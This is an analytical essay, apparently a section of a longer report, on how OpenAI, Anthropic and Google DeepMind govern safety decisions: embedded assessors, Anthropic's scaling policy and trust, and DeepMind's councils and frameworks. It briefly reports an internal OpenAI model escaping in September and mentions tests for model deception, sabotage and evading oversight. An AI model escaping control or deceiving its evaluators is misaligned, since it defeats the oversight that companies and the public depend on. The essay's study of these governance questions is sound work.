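In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce is more limited than Altman's promise.

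Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within its agreed access. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

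Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the most detail about its terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can read safety case documents and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that is available only inside the company. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

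Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a procedure for disputes. A disagreement goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC will also receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. On paper, Transluce therefore has a better route to the directors than the SAG does.

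The public will get less information, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company. This restriction is awkward because the model that escaped in September was an internal one that OpenAI had decided not to finish. Transluce could describe a similar model's problems only to the SSC.

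Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff were worried about. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

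OpenAI answered that the industry had no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Her description seems fair with respect to the models.

Much of the evidence about managers' decisions is in conversations, where the terms are stricter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for others. If an unapproved engineer gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. If an approved engineer says a manager set aside a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain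 how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

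## Anthropic: research leaders who also hold the safety post

Most of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. Two other founders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, had worked on scaling laws, which describe how models predictably improve with more data and computing power. Each later served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for its safety policy, while also holding one of its top technical jobs.

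Amodei disputes the frequent description of the departure as a protest against OpenAI's commercial turn and its 2019 deal with Microsoft. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, and that the disagreement was about how to proceed carefully and whether he could trust the people in charge. He thought it "incredibly unproductive" to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In 2023 he had given Fortune a more technical explanation, saying his group believed strongly that larger models would keep improving and that size alone would not make them safe.

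Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so his account is not neutral, but it fits the company he built. His group seems to have wanted cautious people to run research, rather than a separate team to restrain it.

### Who runs what

Dario Amodei is chief executive. Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Kaplan is chief science officer. Ami Vora took over product in January 2026 from Mike Krieger, who moved to a group that builds experimental products.

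Safety staff work in several parts of the company. Jan Leike, who joined in May 2024 after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, leads alignment research. A Safeguards group builds filters and monitoring for released models, and the Frontier Red Team tests new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

In March 2026 Anthropic separated policy research from government relations. Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run policy, became head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute. The Institute combined the Frontier Red Team with researchers who study AI's social and economic effects. Sarah Heck took over public policy, so people who publish awkward findings about AI no longer share a manager with people who negotiate over legislation. The change also put the red team under a founder who does not build models, although the Institute has no formal role in release decisions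 under the company's safety policy.

The best-known safety departure came a month earlier, when Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned with an open letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The letter did not name a model or a decision, so it contains no safety finding to trace. Dylan Scandinaro also left that month to run preparedness at OpenAI. Two weeks after Sharma's letter, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but no public evidence connects either departure to that change.

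### What the safety officer can decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

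| Party | Powers under the policy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| RSO | Approve Risk Reports and relevant training or release decisions; interpret the policy; oversee its resources; review major contracts | No procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Approve Risk Reports with the RSO; propose changes to the policy with the RSO | Needs the board and the LTBT when a decision rests largely on comparisons with rivals |
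| Board | Approve changes to the policy; receive Risk Reports and quarterly updates on breaches | Usually learns of a decision after the RSO and chief executive have made it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Receive reports and briefings; demand an outside review; approve the reviewers | Only consulted on changes to the policy |

Anthropic's RSO shares in the release decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. If the imaginary Heron belonged to Anthropic and the RSO refused to approve it, the policy, read literally, would block its release, because the RSO and the chief executive must both sign off. But the policy does not cover what happens if the chief executive insists. The chief executive could presumably appoint a different RSO, and the policy does not require the board's consent for that.

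If both approved Heron, the directors and trustees would normally hear about it afterwards. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on their own schedule, not with each launch. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not require the board to approve that analysis first.

An important exception applies when marginal risk analysis, the policy's term for arguing that a model adds little danger because rivals have already released something similar, plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This extra approval is sensible because almost any release looks acceptable when compared with a reckless enough competitor. However, the chief executive and the RSO would probably be the first to judge how large a role the argument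 played.

Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can take it to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the possible recipients must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect whoever made the report. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that prove unfounded, and immediate notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic's revised reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). This helps employees who have noticed something odd but do not want to accuse anyone.

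The policy also bars agreements that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had a milder form of OpenAI's problem with such agreements. In July 2024 McCandlish, then the RSO, acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

About once a year an outside firm must check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the firm does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good. In its own review of the policy's first year, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported the kinds of lapses such a check can find. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then extended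 the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the change also shows that a company that writes its own rules can easily relax a deadline after missing it.

### From required safeguards to reasoned judgements

The policy's first two versions set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and crossing a threshold required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise was always weaker than many people believed. A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

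Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it turned the stronger ones it had planned, such as security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research, is clearly ahead of everyone else, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

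Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, a company that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful developers and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean enormous expense or a halt, so everyone involved had a motive to conclude that it hadn't. The RSO, who had to make that declaration, was also one of the technical leaders whose work it would hold up.

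Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to favor it on balance. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow in practice, and they valued the Risk Reports because these cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead. They also thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested, among other things, requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level.

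Version 3's largest effect on release decisions is that outsiders can check less. Under version 2, a director or an employee could ask whether the required safeguards existed and get something close to a yes or no. Now the chief executive and the RSO decide, mostly by their own judgement, whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, restored some of this by allowing the LTBT to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the LTBT's approval, and the LTBT must receive regular briefings. Without such a demand, a review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each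 declare that the second condition is met, so management cannot block a review by insisting that its redactions are trivial.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They see almost all of the report. Unlike the assessors embedded at OpenAI, they do not work inside the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

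This gives the trustees, for whom the policy mentions no technical staff, a way to get a second measurement of the risk. It does not let them delay a launch. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, which is normally after the RSO and chief executive have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, which would make the reviews much more useful.

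### One person in two jobs

McCandlish, then chief technology officer, was the first RSO. Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024 and remained chief science officer. Both had spent years making models more capable, and neither came from a career in risk management or compliance.

Two problems at OpenAI illustrate the case for this arrangement. Superalignment could not get its promised chips, and GPT-4o's testers had to plead for more time. An RSO who helps to run research can redirect people and computing power without asking another department, and the policy makes the RSO responsible for ensuring that safety work has enough resources. Such a person can also tell a weak test from a strong one. Colleagues may accept a delay more readily from someone who understands how it will affect their work. A founder is also harder to intimidate or quietly replace than a recently hired compliance officer.

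But someone whose main job is to produce better models has a stake in every judgement the RSO makes. The RSO approves the risk assessment, decides what the policy means when it is unclear, receives many of the complaints that Anthropic has broken it, and proposes amendments to it. Kaplan could be honest and still find a reassuring test result slightly more convincing than he should. If the jobs were separated, nobody would have to rely on him to notice this.

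The founders' shareholdings add to the problem. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the founders who share voting control holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which is roughly 1.4% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so greed is probably a smaller worry than it would be elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, and that rule would disqualify both McCandlish and Kaplan from reviewing the reports that an RSO approves.

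The conflict will be sharpest over AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Automating AI research is also the policy's highest threshold, where outside review can become compulsory. A chief science officer who is also RSO would have to decide whether his own division's work had reached that threshold and needed more supervision.

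Anthropic could keep most of the advantages by leaving the chief science officer with the power to stop a model on safety grounds and requiring someone who answers to the board and has no research targets to co-sign any release. By letting staff take complaints about the RSO to a director, Anthropic already concedes that the officer cannot oversee everything, including himself.

### Claude Opus 4 and the stricter safeguards

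In May 2025 a safety finding changed how Anthropic released a model. In tests of Claude Opus 4, people without special expertise drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, so it released Opus 4 on 22 May under ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards than it had ever used.

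Filters now checked conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model, so that stealing a copy would take longer. It released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the ASL-3 safeguards, because that model had scored lower. Since the two models shared a maker, launch date and commercial pressures, the comparison is unusually good evidence that the test results were the reason for the different safeguards, although Anthropic ran and reported the tests itself.

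The case counts in favour of the dual role, because Kaplan was both RSO and chief science officer when he accepted an extra burden on uncertain evidence. But version 2 left him little choice. Since October 2024, it had required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted against the model.

The rules had also given the company time to prepare. Seven months before the launch, Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3, including the real-time filters and procedures for responding quickly when someone found a way around them. Without an approaching threshold, safety staff would have found it harder to persuade anyone to build these safeguards against a danger that no existing model posed. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's successes and is trying to recreate it without binding commitments through its new Frontier Safety Roadmap,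 a published list of safety goals.

### Rules that changed just before they applied

Eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard that the model was about to trigger. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Outside critics accused Anthropic of weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could claim to have met it.

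Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered answers, which they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. It added that few employees could have stolen the model anyway. This argument is reasonable, and an independent security specialist might have accepted it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard and had no model waiting for release. To judge the criticism, one would need to know whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May, and that is not public.

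On 31 March, seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

Something similar happened with automated research. Version 2 had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" describing the risks of misaligned goals and how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which requires AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research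 staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding. Readers therefore got much of the analysis that the old rule would have required, but Anthropic provided it voluntarily. After 24 February, the company was no longer bound to write an affirmative case for the next model.

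Companies revise their tests as they learn about their models, and the people who find a rule unworkable are usually those about to apply it, so it is unsurprising that some revisions come close to a launch. These revisions raise suspicion because the chief executive and the RSO propose them and also certify compliance with them. The board has to approve amendments, but it has not published its reasons for accepting any of these. A fixed delay that kept looser rules from applying to models already in testing would remove most of the suspicion, with few drawbacks.

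### Claude Mythos Preview and a restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers with access to the model could find and exploit such flaws faster than anyone could repair them. It therefore set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software first.

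The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the finding soon afterwards, when the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic also withheld the model, its strongest, from almost all of its usual customers. The reason is a little less certain. Mythos was expensive to run, so a small launch had practical advantages, and describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. But if Anthropic had only wanted to limit demand, it could have charged more, and it spent heavily on free use for the organisations it admitted.

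Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Williams and Freund had noted a few weeks earlier that version 3 of the policy did not mention cyber operations, which version 2 had listed only as something to keep under assessment. So Anthropic's leaders relied on their own judgement in making the company's most costly known release decision on safety grounds.

At OpenAI, worries about flattery and erotica also fell outside the official framework, and staff who raised them struggled to get anyone to act. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, acted on a finding their rules did not cover. This supports the founders' view that who is in charge matters most. It supports the institutions they have built less strongly, because nobody had to use the formal powers of the RSO or the trustees. A different chief executive could have released Mythos to everyone without breaking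 the policy's rules on safeguards.

### The founders' votes and the trust's directors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to disclose who controls the company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who could say no when the mission and commercial pressure conflicted. The prospectus divides that power between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

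| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share, never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the LTBT does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
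| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The Class F share was new. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the share sale, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) lists the seven founders who control the share as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Christopher Olah. McCandlish and Kaplan are therefore among the seven people who control most of the votes. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

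The seven can use their power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A holders. That share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While it lasts, outside investors cannot use a shareholder vote to force the company to release a model sooner or to be more careful.

The LTBT is meant to be a check independent of the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. In October it had one vacancy and four members: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its early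 members included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who left in 2024. The trustees can commission outside reviews, which partly makes up for the lack of a safety specialist if they know when to do so.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But Popular AI points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from approving Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals, they could stop a release only through the directors they appoint. A majority of the board could presumably order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

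One vacancy can remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three trust directors and three others, including both Amodeis. The company charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split evenly over a release he wanted.

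Shareholders can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company disclosed that a large enough majority could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, argued that Anthropic had therefore never shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be.

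After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could now overrule the trust, but that neither the founders nor outside investors could do so alone. Employees would be more sympathetic than shareholders in a safety dispute, and at least 200 of them will have read the unredacted Risk Report. But they also work for the founders, and many own stock that would fall if the board dismissed Amodei or withheld a profitable model.

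OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 because they lacked information and then lost the staff's support. Anthropic has dealt with the information problem fairly well, since the trustees get regular briefings and can send in their own reviewers. But if the trust's directors removed Amodei over a release and most of the staff sided with him, the founders and employees could legally overrule the trust by a vote, without needing to threaten to resign.

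## Google DeepMind: a research laboratory joined to a product company

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, whereas Anthropic's founders kept control of their company through its share structure. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win back some independence, but failed. Google later gave DeepMind responsibility for its main AI models, the chatbot that runs on them and much of its safety research.

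### The attempt to leave Google's control

As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board for DeepMind's technology. DeepMind never disclosed who sat on it. Its managers later sought a legal structure that would limit Google's control, because they believed no single corporation should control very powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a structure like those nonprofits use among their proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. A board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

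Alphabet had an obvious reason to refuse DeepMind autonomy. It covered DeepMind's losses, which were £477 million in 2019, and few companies would pay that much for a laboratory that could withhold its results. Autonomy would also have done less for product safety than it might seem, because Google had a second large AI group, Google Brain, and could have built products on Brain's models even if DeepMind objected.

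Independence would have mattered more for decisions about DeepMind's own technology. The founders had reportedly sold the company on the condition that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. In 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned and described a failed attempt to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Employees of a Google division could only object, whereas a separate DeepMind with its own directors might have been able to refuse.

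### The paper Google did not want its name on

Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics took place outside DeepMind, in Google Research. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In 2020 they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper argued that ever-larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from training data too large to document, and produced text so fluent that readers could think the models understood it. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

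Gebru's manager approved the paper for submission to a conference. In November a vice-president told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

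Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a memo. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said reviewers from several parts of the company then found that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice and had not enforced the two-week rule on others.

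Dean's scholarly objection may have had some merit, since a survey of a technology's harms should cover attempts to reduce them. Authors normally answer such an objection by adding references, but Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper and did not offer to let her revise it. She could not argue with the reviewers because she did not have their names or full comments. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021 with Gebru's name and an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google's reviewers could therefore keep a finding from appearing under the company's name, but they could not suppress a paper that also had authors outside Google.

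Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems, in breach of its code of conduct and security rules. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts can be true. Google does not appear to have published evidence of how sensitive the documents were, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have dismissed another employee for the same thing.

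The dispute was about the right to measure and describe a risk, which comes before the other decision rights. It was not about a release, because the paper did not test a particular product. An ethics researcher at Google who saw two team leaders leave within three months had good reason to choose safer subjects. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, and Google promised to change its research review.

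Publication remained contentious after the merger with DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws. Commercial secrecy is a more ordinary reason to withhold a paper than dislike of its findings, but it can keep the same findings from the public.

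### Moving the safety staff closer to the models

ChatGPT's success ended DeepMind's remaining separation from Google's products. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with Brain in April 2023 to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Most later changes brought more staff under the same management.

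| Date | Change | Effect on safety and ethics staff |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Google creates a responsible AI group under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president | The Ethical AI team gets a new head |
| April 2023 | Brain and DeepMind merge | DeepMind's safety researchers stay under Hassabis; the responsible AI group stays in Google Research |
| Early 2024 | Google breaks up Responsible Innovation, which checked projects against its AI principles | Reviewers move to Trust and Safety, a company-wide group |
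| April 2024 | Pichai consolidates model development in Google DeepMind | The responsible AI group moves from Google Research to Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Safety researchers keep their managers but now share a chief with the product team |
| August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over from Hassabis | All of the unit's safety staff come under its former technology chief |

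Pichai said Google made the April 2024 move because responsible AI staff should be closer to where it builds its models. OpenAI gave much the same reason when it put safety under research two years later. The October move went further than OpenAI's, because Hassabis was now in charge of the researchers who trained Gemini, the people who tested it for danger and the team that wanted to put it in a chatbot. He could settle a dispute among them without involving another Google executive, whereas at OpenAI a dispute between safety staff and the consumer business would have to go up to Altman.

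Whoever holds such a post has a lot of influence over safety. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis became the unit's chairman and gave up its daily management, while Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. In a memo to staff, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his "primary focus" was delivering the plans for Gemini with "absolute intention and velocity". A new manager at a company behind its rivals would naturally write this, but safety staff can also infer from it what their chief expects to be judged on.

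Some testers still work separately from developers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a smaller model released that August, the specialists who attack a model by hand are outside its development team and share only high-level findings with it, which gives developers less opportunity to train the model to pass the test. But testers outside the development team can still report, ultimately, to the same person as the developers.

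### Which council approves a model?

In early 2025, outsiders could tell fairly well who decided whether a Google DeepMind model was safe to release. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles and advised research and product teams. Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which studied the risks of very advanced AI and recommended precautions.

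Published descriptions differed on how much power the first council had. Google DeepMind's website described it as advising and partnering with teams, whereas model cards for the Gemini 2.5 series said the council had reviewed test results and "made release decisions". Under version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, bodies "such as" the two councils and a third at Google, the Trust & Safety Compliance Council, would approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability.

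Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, names none of them. Once a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Because this function must approve the release, it has more power on paper than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the framework does not identify the function or its chair, or specify what happens if Pichai or Kavukcuoglu disagrees with it. The function might be Ibrahim and King's council, a committee elsewhere in Google or a single executive.

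Version 3.1 also added a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is close to what the EU's Code of Practice calls for, but it does not say what those responsibilities are. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the update improved the framework overall but calls this section thin and notes the limited external accountability. Google's employees presumably know whom to ask, but if the imaginary Heron were a Google model, a journalist or legislator could not find out from the framework who had accepted the risk.

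Before the approval, someone must judge whether the model has reached either of the framework's two kinds of capability level. A model reaches a Tracked Capability Level if it could cause significant harm without safeguards, and a Critical Capability Level if the harm could be severe. An alert threshold, set a little below each critical level, warns that a model is getting close. If a model has reached neither kind of level, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework, and the governance function need not review the residual risk. The framework doesn't specify who makes this judgement.

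Deciding how dangerous a model is can require fine judgement, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some expert testers got accurate, usable information for every step of two scenarios involving biological, chemical or similar weapons, so the model reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind still placed it below the critical level, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The company also ruled out the lower, tracked level, judging that the model lacked the "actionable depth" to complete the scenarios that most worried the company.

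These findings appear to conflict, but the difference is probably that the levels concern help to people with low or medium resources, who could not steer the model as the experts did. That distinction is sensible, but it relies heavily on the testers' estimate of what an amateur could manage, and the result decided whether the framework required a further approval.

Google may also raise the alert threshold after a model sets off an alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. When it assesses the residual risk of misuse, it can consider that a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google requires no extra approval or announcement when it relies on that argument.

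Some of Google's rules are firmer. The framework requires approval before certain high-risk internal uses of models that have crossed its thresholds for automated AI research or for evading oversight. This requirement addresses the kind of risk that led to OpenAI's escapes. Google also sets "required launch thresholds" for child safety. Those apply to a more familiar harm, and specialists have had longer to develop tests for it.

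### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before its release and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published them.

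A six-page card followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meagre. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", and called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, deferred the full report until the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened in June.

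In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the model experimental, and a company might reasonably wait for the final version before writing a long report. I think the parliamentarians had the stronger argument, because within days anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge, and labelling a model experimental does not make it less able to help someone do harm. Nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests, but for three weeks the public could not tell whether there had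 been a safety finding.

Google has published model cards more quickly since then, with one possible exception. The table compares the dates in *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website, with the release dates.

| Model | General release | Model card | Fuller safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experiment | 16 April 2025 | June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 |
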